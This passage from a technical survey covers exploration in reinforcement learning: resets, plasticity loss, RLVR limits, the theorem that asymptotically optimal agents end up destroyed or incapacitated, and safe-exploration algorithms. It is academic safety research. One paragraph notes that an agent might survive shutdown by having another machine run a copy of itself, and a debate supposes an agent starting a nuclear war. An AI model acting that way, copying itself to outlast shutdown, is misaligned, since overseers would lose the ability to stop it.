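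| DrQ, simulated movement from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

With resets, average scores over the middle half of the results rose by 26% to 34%, although the confidence intervals for SAC overlap. Resets helped more when the agent trained more on each piece of data, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance.

The resets worked even when the researchers reused the same random seed, which returned the network to exactly the same starting parameters. The reset network starts with a full buffer instead of an empty one, so it has different experience, and the result is consistent with the point about the deterministic Bayesian agent. Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly reduced performance.

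For the same reason, a network reset does little to correct a self-reinforcing bad prior. The pessimist's buffer contains no data about the new learning rule. After retraining, the network would again value the old rule at 0.5. Its estimate for the new rule would depend on the random initialisation, which usually gives values near 0. The agent might try the new rule in the first few steps after a reset, before the network relearns the old rule's value, but nothing ensures that it will.

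Performance also drops after each reset. In tasks where the primacy bias wasn't a problem, agents needed a few thousand steps to recover. Nikishin and colleagues suggested training the new network on the stored data before letting it act, or choosing actions from a mixture of the old and new agents for a while. *AltNet* (2025) describes another solution, Reset Deep Ensembles, which keeps several networks and resets only one at a time.

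Researchers now treat the primacy bias as part of a wider problem called plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that don't always occur together: some units stop responding to any input, the weights grow too large, and the network's internal features become less varied. It also reports that standard networks can lose all their plasticity within a few million training steps when their tasks keep changing. *AltNet* cautions that nobody has identified the exact cause.

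*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, showed severe plasticity loss over thousands of image-recognition tasks. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, reinitialises a small number of little-used units throughout ordinary training, without restarting the whole network. The method maintained plasticity in all their supervised experiments, but their test with reinforcement learning was preliminary.

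*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents lose the most plasticity very early in training, especially when their observations are noisy. Plasticity loss after each reset shrank over time, and it eventually almost disappeared in agents that used only resets. It may therefore be better to reset often at first and less often later, which would also reduce the harm from the temporary drops in performance.

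### Redrawing the beliefs

A belief restart gives the agent a new prior, drawn at random. Averaging over all the priors it might draw can lead to quite different behavior. For example, if w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5. An agent that acts on this average never switches to the new learning rule, while one that acts on a single draw switches 37.5% of the time.

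Thompson sampling also acts on one sampled belief at a time, but it samples from the agent's own posterior, so a very pessimistic agent may wait a long time for an optimistic sample. To avoid this, a designer has to draw the new beliefs from some other distribution, and a poor choice of distribution could introduce new errors.

The agent should keep its records when it replaces its prior, just as a reset network keeps its replay buffer. Otherwise, an agent that had discovered the better rule might forget it and go back to the old one. If the agent applies the new prior to everything it has seen, a single past reward of 0.8 rules out the pessimistic hypothesis, whatever value below 1 it draws for w.

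Keeping the records also limits how often the agent repeats unsuccessful tests. In the earlier example with noisy rewards, an agent gave up after seeing two more 0s than 1s, when the odds against the new rule were 16 to 1, but would have continued at 5.3 to 1. If it kept the same data and redrew its prior, it would try again if the new w was below 0.25. After five more 0s than 1s, w would have to be below about 0.005. Redrawing the prior can therefore overcome a belief based on little evidence, but is much less likely to overturn one based on many failed tests.

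All this assumes that the agent survives its tests. If the switch were permanent and the new rule actually gave a reward of 0, the five uniform redraws described above would ruin 90% of the agents.

### A pretrained language model as a prior

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from existing text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The pretrained model, or base model, acts as a prior because it determines which answers the learner is likely to try.

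This prior gives every possible answer some probability, but that probability may be too small to matter. If a correct answer has a one-in-a-million chance, it appears at least once in 10,000 samples only about 1% of the time. With 16 samples each time the problem comes up, the model would need 62,500 rounds on average to produce it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a group of 16 wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from. Restarting training from the same base model hardly helps, because if each of ten independent runs has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%.

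Researchers dispute whether RLVR can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 in repeated attempts, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

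Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest solvable problems in one test and found at least one sound derivation for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses could not explain its success. Making the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between the two models. They call the pretrained prior a "double-edged sword". It makes it possible to find rewards, but almost anything unlike the base model's usual answers is nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model close to those answers.

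The best-known claim on the other side comes from ProRL, a project that trained a small model for much longer than usual. *BroRL* (2025) cites it as showing that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report, explains the role of resets in such training. The training objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy, initially the base model, and over time this penalty can come to dominate the objective and slow learning. When progress stalls or performance drops, the researchers replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model and clear the optimizer's memory.

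In theory, moving the reference in this way can have a large effect if the optimizer is perfect. With a penalty weight of c, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/c). If c is 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million correct answer rises to about 2%, and after the reference moves to this new policy, the same step raises it to 99.8%. A real optimizer has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it, and moving the reference does nothing to produce that first sample.

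NVIDIA's model improved by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles, but these figures are for single attempts, so they don't show whether it could solve problems that the base model couldn't. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at NVIDIA, tested ProRL's models with up to thousands of attempts per problem. One version solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. In a puzzle about counting legs, it was right 28% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. After 1,024 attempts, however, the base model had solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model only 30%.

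Chance alone would make some problems look newly solvable and others newly unsolvable. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will miss that problem in 37% of tests with 8,192 attempts. But if the two models were equally able, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 48 gains and 175 losses. The results support the conclusion that training can make some new problems solvable but currently loses more than it gains.

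Several studies from 2026 focus on the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. Part of this may be luck, because a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of being solved in a second set of 256 attempts without any training. In a more convincing experiment, updating only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

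*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can reach answers that it almost never sampled before. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it has about a one in a million chance of getting the whole solution right. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate for each step to 90%, which would raise that chance to 12%, so the model doesn't have to find the long solution by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training and emerged later. This suggests that training builds some new behaviour, but new features alone don't show that the model can solve new problems.

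*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the losses, which is that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct but does harm when the correct answer is present but rare. It proposes protecting such problems during training, and most of its method's benefit came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because Yue and colleagues measured the overall result of current methods, while several of the later studies show that models can learn to solve particular problems they could not solve before.

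Some proposed remedies increase exploration. *BroRL* uses many more samples per problem and proves that this reduces a harmful effect of unsampled answers. If a correct answer has a 1% chance, 16 samples include it 15% of the time and 512 include it 99% of the time. If it has a one-in-a-million chance, 512 samples include it only 0.05% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes a curriculum, so that the model is not left with only problems it never solves.

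*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) applies Go-Explore's idea to text. The method finds points in an answer where the model's uncertainty about how to continue was high, and samples new continuations from there. Restoring a partial answer is easy, since the program only has to copy the text. In the 20-step example, restarting after ten correct steps raises the chance of finishing from one in a million to one in 1,024. But if the only difficult step is one that the model writes once in a million tries, restarting just before it leaves the chance at one in a million.

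## What required exploration costs when mistakes are permanent

A program that makes a language model resume a half-written answer can discard the result if it is bad. Many other actions can't be undone, and adopting a new learning rule may be one of them. Requiring an agent to try such an action will correct its fear if the fear is mistaken, but will ruin the agent if the fear is justified.

### Heaven or hell

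Marcus Hutter gave a simple example in 2005. An agent has two actions. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other leads to hell, where it is 0 at every step. The two possible environments differ only in which action leads where. The agent has to choose at the first step, before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected regret after m steps is pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other, so it is at least m/2 in one of them. Better learning wouldn't help, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after its choice has become permanent. A third action that safely gives a reward of 0.5 per step wouldn't help either, since an agent that kept taking it would have a regret of m/2 in both environments. Leike and colleagues cite this problem to explain why worst-case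 regret in general environments grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The permanent version of the running example is a milder form of the same choice. The pessimist with w = 0.9 has mostly been wrong so far, but suppose now that it is right. If it has to try the new rule with probability 0.01 at each step, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of ruining itself within 100 steps.

Until the agent switches, a world with a good new rule and a world with a bad one look the same to it. Any exploration schedule therefore has exactly the same chance of rescuing a mistaken pessimist as of ruining a correct one:

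| Exploration rate | Chance of a switch by step 100 | Chance that the agent ever switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1/t² from step 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Constant 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 1/t from step 2 | 99% | 100% |

Agents that explore for information can ruin themselves even faster. At w = 0.9, Inq (with η = 1) switches with probability at least 0.325 at each step, so it has at least a 98% chance of ruining itself within ten steps.

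With a discount factor of 0.99, the 1% requirement raises the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.65 if the new rule is good and lowers it to 0.25 if the rule is bad. It therefore raises the expected value only if the true chance of ruin is below 0.375. The threshold is the same for switching deliberately, because the requirement only makes the agent switch at a random time. A designer who imposes it on an agent with w = 0.9 is assuming that the agent's belief is badly wrong.

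### Why a long-run optimal agent tries everything

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, who designed Inq, proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this danger affects every agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whatever its exploration schedule.

Their theorem concerns any event that might happen in the agent's lifetime, and depends on whether the agent still has access to it. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and some computable plan, followed for k consecutive steps from that situation, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

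The theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach its maximum of 1. Under its assumptions, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will happen or become inaccessible to it with probability 1.

The proof rests on what the paper calls the Try Everything lemma. Take any computable plan of any finite length, and any recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often. The agent will carry out the plan from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1. The argument runs as follows:

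1. Suppose that the agent has completed a plan nine times. After that it is infinitely often just one action away from completing it a tenth time, but it never takes that action.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth completion and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to become optimal there too.
3. The agent never completes the plan a tenth time, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. In the imaginary one, it could attain a value of 1 whenever it is one action away, but its own value stays below 1 by some margin. Its shortfall therefore doesn't go to 0, which contradicts strong optimality.
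4. The agent therefore can't keep stopping one action short. It takes the first action of the plan infinitely often, which repeatedly leaves it one action short of completing the first two. It must then complete those infinitely often as well, and so on up to the full length of the plan.

The theorem follows quickly from the lemma. If each completion brings the event about with probability at least ε, the chance that it still hasn't happened after N separate completions is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001, this bound falls to 1% after 4,603 completions, and it approaches 0 as the number of completions grows.

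The heaven in step 2 doesn't have to exist. The agent takes the risk because it cannot rule out that one more attempt would lead there. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump to find out.

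### "Destroyed" or "incapacitated"

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event that the agent gets destroyed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave open what counts as destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. But an agent might arrange for another machine to run a copy of it before the original stops running, and on some theories of personal identity it would then have survived. The theorem applies to every event, so it holds whichever definition is used, and it also covers damage the agent could do to other things.

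An agent that is never destroyed must at some point lose every dependable opportunity to destroy itself. A chess program never had such an opportunity, but an advanced agent acting in the physical world would have to lose much of its ability. The paper compares this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives patients the means to harm themselves. In the running example, the agent would never switch only if it lost the ability to, perhaps because a supervisor locked its code. Losing that ability would protect the agent if its pessimism were correct, but would leave it stuck if its pessimism were mistaken.

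A second theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality, where the shortfall has to vanish only on average. Such an agent can pass up opportunities that become rare enough, so the event either happens or stops being "regularly" accessible. Access is regular if the opportunities keep making up more than some fixed fraction of all steps. An agent that can switch learning rules at every step, or at every thousandth step, will therefore eventually switch, but weak optimality would allow it to refuse forever if it could switch only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

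Without the No Heaven assumption, the third step of the proof fails. An agent whose value already approaches 1 has almost nothing to gain from an imaginary heaven, so it can be optimal without any further tests. This exception is narrow, because a reward of 1 at every other step has a value of only about 0.5, and even a value that levels off at 0.99 leaves a lasting shortfall of 0.01. Designers could in principle use the exception by giving the agent near-maximal rewards forever and making sure it recognises this, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that this would amount to freezing its policy. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible, so the exception gives no protection from them.

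The theorems apply to an agent that runs forever and do not specify when the disaster will occur. A designer can postpone the dangerous test for longer than anyone will run the agent, for example by giving a Thompson sampler an extremely pessimistic prior. However, the agent will then also take longer to discover that a feared action is harmless.

A designer can also escape the theorems by ruling out some environments in advance, because the theorems apply only to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this the right setting for advanced agents in the real world. If the result held only for problems with finitely many states, one could hope that the danger would shrink as technology improves, as it might with crashes of self-driving cars. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring, which others had treated as a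 defect, seems reasonable.

### Regret and the ability to recover

An agent in a trap has no shortfall, but it does have regret, because regret is measured from the starting point. If the pessimist switches to a bad rule at step 100, its regret grows by 0.5 at every later step and is close to 500,000 after a million steps.

Refusing to explore doesn't guarantee low regret either. Let p be the probability that the agent ever switches. In the long run, the agent loses an average of 0.5p per step if the new rule is bad and 0.3(1 − p) if it is good. The larger of these two losses is smallest at p = 0.375, where both equal 0.1875, so no choice of p makes both zero.

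Low regret is possible in recoverable environments. In symbols, the recoverability condition of Leike and colleagues is

the largest possible |E*[V*(hₜ)] − Eπ[V*(hₜ)]| → 0 as t → ∞.

The first average is over histories that the best policy produces, and the second is over histories that some other policy π produces. With a permanent switch to a bad rule, the gap is 0.5 at all times, so the condition fails.

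Recoverability and asymptotic optimality in mean together lead to low regret. An asymptotically optimal agent's value gets close to the best value attainable from where it is, and recoverability brings that best value close to the best attainable from where an ideal agent would be. The average loss per step then goes to 0, given the conditions on discounting mentioned earlier. If the discount weights could drop to 0 or swing between high and low, the agent would give too little weight to some steps and might lose a lot of reward on them.

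Suppose that undoing a switch to the bad rule takes ten steps without reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent about to take those steps has a value of 0.452 instead of 0.5. The gap of 0.048 is the same at step 100 and at step one million, so the environment is not recoverable, even though it looks harmless. Leike and colleagues mention discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which make the agent look further ahead as it gets older. With these weights, the same ten steps leave a gap of 0.024 at step 10,000 and 0.0025 at step one million, and the environment is recoverable.

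An agent that knows its environment perfectly can still have linear regret if it can't recover from its choices. Suppose it must choose once between a reward of 0.5 per step forever and a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, followed by 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option has a normalized value of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the agent takes it. After 1,000 steps, it has collected 10 units of reward instead of the 500 it would have collected from the first option. Discounting can therefore cause part of the loss from a permanent mistake, and more knowledge would not prevent that part.

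### States that the agent can never reach

UCRL2's regret bound, which grows with the diameter of the environment, gives no guarantee if some state is out of reach. This can happen for a harmless reason. For example, a designer might list every combination of position and speed for a simulated car, including some that the car can never get into. An optimistic agent has no data on those states, so it assumes that they give the maximum reward forever. No finite amount of data can rule out a tiny chance that a familiar action leads there. If only the long-run average reward counts, a tiny chance at every step is as good as a large one, because the agent has to get there only once. Poor policies then look as good as the best one, and the agent may never learn to prefer the policies that actually yield high reward.

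In 2018, Ronan Fruit, Matteo Pirotta and Alessandro Lazaric showed that existing optimistic algorithms can suffer linear regret for this reason. Their own algorithm, TUCRL, rules out transitions from an action to unvisited states once the agent has tried that action often enough. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, and the bound depends only on the part of the environment that the agent can reach. They also proved that when the agent doesn't know which states are reachable, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first losing reward at a constant rate for a time that is exponential in the parameters of the problem.

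This guarantee assumes that the agent starts in a set of states where it can always get from any state to any other. TUCRL therefore corrects the agent's false belief that it can reach a highly rewarding state, but it doesn't protect the agent from entering a bad state that it can never leave.

### Forced exploration or a better prior

A participant in the 2015 LessWrong discussion of dogmatic priors proposed a learning phase. Early in the agent's development, while it was less capable than people, an operator would override its controls and make it produce many different outputs, which would show it that deviating does not lead to hell. Given enough time, agents with different universal priors should end up with the same beliefs, although an absurd prior would take extremely long to correct. The agent would start to maximise expected reward by its own beliefs only after this phase.

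Another participant asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. For example, the agent's prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up. No training that an operator would be willing to run would provide evidence against this hypothesis, so the agent would still believe it afterward. The participant concluded that a learning phase is unnecessary if the prior is good and may not be enough if the prior is bad.

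The proposer replied that an agent might need the exploration phase even with the right prior. A designer can write down a formula for a prior, but the agent can't immediately work out everything that follows from it, so at first the agent will in effect use a different one. The proposer also thought an AI was more fragile than a human learner, because it can modify itself in ways that do irreversible damage. The objector conceded that there might be a "semi-good" prior that reliably becomes good after a certain amount of forced exploration, but knew of no proposal for one.

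The sun example shows that the learning phase can correct only some false beliefs. If an agent wrongly fears an action, an operator can correct this by making the agent take the action in a setting where people already know it is safe. This method doesn't work when the agent wrongly expects a good result from an action that people consider too dangerous to test.

A different proposal was to require a minimum rate of exploration. Its proponent said that an agent that explores everything will discover the truth if it survives, but will almost certainly kill itself, while a dogmatic AIXI survives for a long time with false beliefs. The ideal would be the smallest amount of exploration that lets an agent escape its false beliefs.

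The objector answered that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and an experiment could decide between them but would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, so a minimum exploration rate can't settle the question. A different bad prior could also make AIXI explore too much, and a minimum wouldn't prevent that. An agent with the correct prior would explore the right amount without a required minimum.

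The proponent thought that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior were equivalent in theory. In practice, it might be easier to find a rate that works for ordinary priors than to be sure that ordinary priors lead to enough exploration, though this was only the proponent's impression. The objector pointed out that a prior can make the agent explore more after some observations and less after others, which a single exploration rate cannot do. The proponent agreed that the two would differ in practice, but argued that an agent with a simple exploration rate is easier to predict.

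A fixed exploration rate does not depend on the risk of each action. A 1% requirement applies equally to an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a trap and an action with a nine-in-ten chance. Even an agent that tests only actions that look fairly safe is likely to ruin itself if it tests enough of them. If it tries 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being a trap, it has a 63% chance of ruin.

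A third participant defended random exploration for tasks where the agent can't fall into a trap or where it starts over after every attempt, as a program that plays Atari games does. They agreed that random exploration would not suit a general agent in the open physical world.

The objector had the better argument about permanent mistakes. A minimum exploration rate changes the agent's behaviour only when it overrides the agent's beliefs, so it helps only if the designer judges the danger better than the agent does. A designer who can do that could build that judgement into the prior. But the objector could not say what the right prior was, and nobody has since found a natural reference machine. A designer who suspects that a prior is too pessimistic, but doesn't know where it is wrong, may have only crude ways to correct it.

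### Learning about a trap before reaching it

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, later proposed a condition under which an agent can learn about a world's traps before reaching them. The condition concerns a series of learners, each more powerful than the last. The first rarely falls into traps, so it can explore for a while at little risk. Its observations are enough to keep the second learner's rate of falling into traps low, and so on. For example, if the first learner has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin per step and runs for 10,000 steps, its total risk is about 1%. If the total risk then halves with each new learner, the risk of the whole series stays below 2%, however many learners it has.

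Kosoy saw evolution, humanity and the individual person as such a series, which advanced AI might continue. In billions of years of trial and error, evolution has never produced a gene that destroyed all life, which suggests that so much destruction is hard to cause. A critic replied that most species have gone extinct, and that trial and error would not have been enough to prevent nuclear war, which people avoid through constant thought.

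They also disagreed about posterior sampling. Kosoy noted that a posterior-sampling agent doesn't have to try something it already knows to be bad. The critic asked what would happen if the agent gave a weight of 5% to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. The agent would then have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it drew a hypothesis, and a 64% chance of having started one after 20 draws.

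Kosoy suggested a prior that would lower the weight of such hypotheses. It multiplies the original weight of each environment by e^(−βL), where L is how much worse the agent's own policy would do there than the best policy, and β sets how strongly L reduces the weight. The policy and the prior depend on each other, so the designer has to find a pair that is consistent. An agent that does not plan to start a war would lose a great deal if war were good, so it would give that hypothesis very little weight.

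In the running example, however, this method can create a self-reinforcing belief. Suppose the original weights are equal, β is 10, and there are none of the small random errors that Kosoy's version also allows for. An agent that keeps the old rule would lose 0.3 if the new one were good and nothing if it were bad, so the odds of ruin rise to e³, or about 20 to 1, and keeping the old rule looks right. An agent that switches would lose 0.5 if the new rule were bad, so the odds of ruin fall to about 1 to 150, and switching looks right. Each choice is consistent with the belief it produces, and the formula does not determine which belief is true.

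The critic called the proposal a hack because it assumes that the world is favorable to the agent without specifying how. A better approach would start from the particular features of the world that make traps avoidable. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and most effects stay local and fade. Small systems often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. If there are many copies of an agent, some can fail while others learn from those failures and take over the failed copies' resources.

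Kosoy replied that several of these features describe a world that is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody disturbs it too much. The critic found the research direction interesting but doubted that the real world meets this condition, since people can't start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. An agent that relied on the condition would therefore not be safe to run. The critic expected that a roughly Bayesian agent would have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it already knew, but did not expect any asymptotically optimal agent to be both useful and reasonably safe.

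## Exploring only where the agent can return or stay within safety limits

An agent can use what it already knows to decide which experiments are safe enough to try. It then can't be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that an agent with that property would end up destroyed or incapacitated. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the alternatives by what they assume: that the agent can recover from every error, that it has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help. Most work on safe exploration relies on prior knowledge, such as a map, a few safe states or a cautious policy. If this knowledge is too pessimistic, it can keep the agent from finding out that an option is safe.

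### Keeping a way back

A beginner learning to fly a model helicopter at first stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) formalizes this precaution. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about its environment.

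The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. In one example, two worlds are equally likely, and the way home starts with a different state in each. A way home exists in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know which route is the right one, so the trip counts as unsafe.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm takes as inputs a prior belief, a discount factor, a safety level δ and a rule for exploration bonuses. It repeats these steps:

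1. Update the belief, and treat the current state as home.
2. Replace the possible environments by their average, with a penalty wherever the result of an action is uncertain.
3. Find the return policy with the best estimated chance of getting home from each state.
4. Among the exploration policies whose estimated chance of return is at least δ, find the one with the highest reward plus bonus, and take its first action.

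The penalty keeps the estimate from exceeding the chance of return implied by the agent's beliefs. Each plan is therefore δ-safe if those beliefs are right, but the risk can add up because the algorithm replans at every step. An agent that took the full 2% risk allowed by δ = 0.98 at 35 separate decisions would have less than a 50% chance of still being able to return.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend slopes too steep for it to climb. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps. The reduction was 7,680 units at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Without a safety constraint it was only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all.

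The rule can also correct some pessimistic beliefs. In a smaller test, the agent could see the height of neighbouring squares. It first rejected a move because it knew of no way back, then accepted it after seeing more of the map from safe squares.

In the permanent version of the running example, however, a return requirement prevents the switch no matter how good the new learning rule is. Even an agent certain of getting 0.8 would stay with 0.5, because it could not go back. If the agent could leave the new rule when it was good but not when it was bad, its chance of being able to return would be about 1 − w. With a required chance of δ = 0.98, it would switch only if w was below about 0.02, whereas an agent without the constraint would switch at any w below 0.375. The constraint therefore does not help the pessimist with w = 0.9 discover its mistake, and it also stops agents with much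 milder doubts from switching.

### Certifying the next state

The Mars rover could look ahead before it moved, but an agent that can measure safety only in its current state has to infer whether the next state is safe. To allow this inference, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that safety changes smoothly from one state to the next.

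In their model, each state has an unknown safety score that must not fall below a threshold h. The agent knows where every action leads and can take noisy measurements of the score. It predicts the scores of other states with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that lets measurements at one point inform predictions at similar points. It also has a Lipschitz bound L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance. The other inputs to the algorithm, SafeMDP, are the threshold and a set of starting states that the designer knows to be safe and mutually reachable. The algorithm works as follows:

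1. Calculate a lower and an upper limit for the score of each state from the measurements so far.
2. Certify a state as safe if, for some state already in the safe set, the lower limit minus L times the distance between the two is at least h.
3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from that set in one step and get back through certified states.
4. Find the states in the safe set where a good measurement could certify something new. Go to the most uncertain of them by a safe path, and measure there.
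5. Stop when no such state remains or the uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance.

If the assumptions hold, with high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state and, in a finite number of measurements, explores everything it could safely reach, up to the chosen tolerance. This guarantee covers the whole run, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's applies to each plan separately.

The choice of L can determine whether the agent explores at all. Suppose the states lie one unit apart on a line, and the agent has measured a safety margin (the score minus the threshold) of 1 at its starting state. If L is 0.5, the agent assumes that the margin falls by at most 0.5 per unit. The next state must then have a margin of at least 0.5, so the agent certifies it and can move there. If L is 2, the next state's margin could be as low as −1, so the agent never leaves its starting state, even if every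 state on the line has a margin of 1.

More measurements at the starting state don't help, because they only confirm the margin of 1. They would help if the agent were unsure of that margin. Suppose L = 0.5 and the agent's lower limit on the starting margin is 0.4. The agent can't certify the next state, because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, but it can once more measurements raise the lower limit to 0.8. Updating corrects an overly pessimistic estimate of something the agent measures, but not a bound the designer fixed in advance.

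A bound that is too low causes the opposite failure. If the agent assumes the margin will fall by at most 0.5 but it really falls by 1.5, the agent certifies the next state as safe and enters it, even though the true margin there is −0.5.

Letting the agent learn the bound L from data would not remove the problem. A fall of 1.5 between neighbouring states shows that a bound of 0.5 is too low, but the agent may discover this only by entering an unsafe state. No measurements can show that a bound of 2 is too high, because there might be a drop that steep somewhere the agent hasn't been. With L = 2, the agent can certify only its starting state, so it never moves, and the safety guarantee still holds.

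Smaller steps can make up for a bound that is too high. If there were a state every quarter of a unit, L = 2 would allow a fall of only 0.5 per step, and the agent could move on as long as each measured margin was at least 0.5. Turchetta and colleagues note that a finer map would let their rover explore with more cautious settings. But if a stretch of the line were unsafe, the agent could never reach the safe states beyond it, even with smaller steps.

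SafeMDP was tested on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, which included a crater the rover could not climb out of. In 525 rounds, the algorithm explored over 80% of the area that was safe to reach. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored steep slopes crossed the edge of the crater. A third avoided danger but did not look for measurements that would enlarge the safe set, and explored only a small part of the area.

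For this test, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the smoothness of the Gaussian process and used narrower intervals than the theorem requires. They also used L only to choose where to measure, because the theorem's settings make the agent very conservative. The experiment therefore shows that the approach can work on real terrain but does not test the guarantee.

### Safety at every step and safety on average

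SafeMDP requires every state to be safe. Another common approach is to let the agent run up a limited amount of harm. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for a collision. The agent's task is to

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step and d is a limit chosen by the designer.

This limits harm only on average. With d = 1, the agent is allowed one collision in every episode, or 100 collisions in 1% of episodes and none in the others. For permanent harm, even a small limit can be too high. If ruin counts as 1 and d is 0.01, the agent is allowed a 1% risk of ruin in every episode, and these risks add up just as they do under a 1% exploration requirement.

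*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also defines safety state by state, with a function that must not exceed zero in any safe state. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) requires the total cost to stay at zero. If costs can't be negative, setting d = 0 has the same effect, because any chance of a collision would raise the average cost above zero. The same paper considers agents that learn from records with no unsafe examples. These records don't show what is dangerous, so the agent also gets a written description of what it must avoid.

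Standard algorithms for constrained MDPs meet the limit only once they have finished learning. For safe exploration, the policy in every episode has to meet it, although the agent does not yet know what its actions will do. A common solution has three steps:

1. Keep all the models of the environment that are consistent with the data so far.
2. Allow only policies whose expected cost is at most d under the worst of these models.
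3. Run one of the allowed policies, and use the results to rule out more models.

The inputs are an initial set of models, a cost function, the limit d and usually at least one safe starting policy. If the true model is in the set, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

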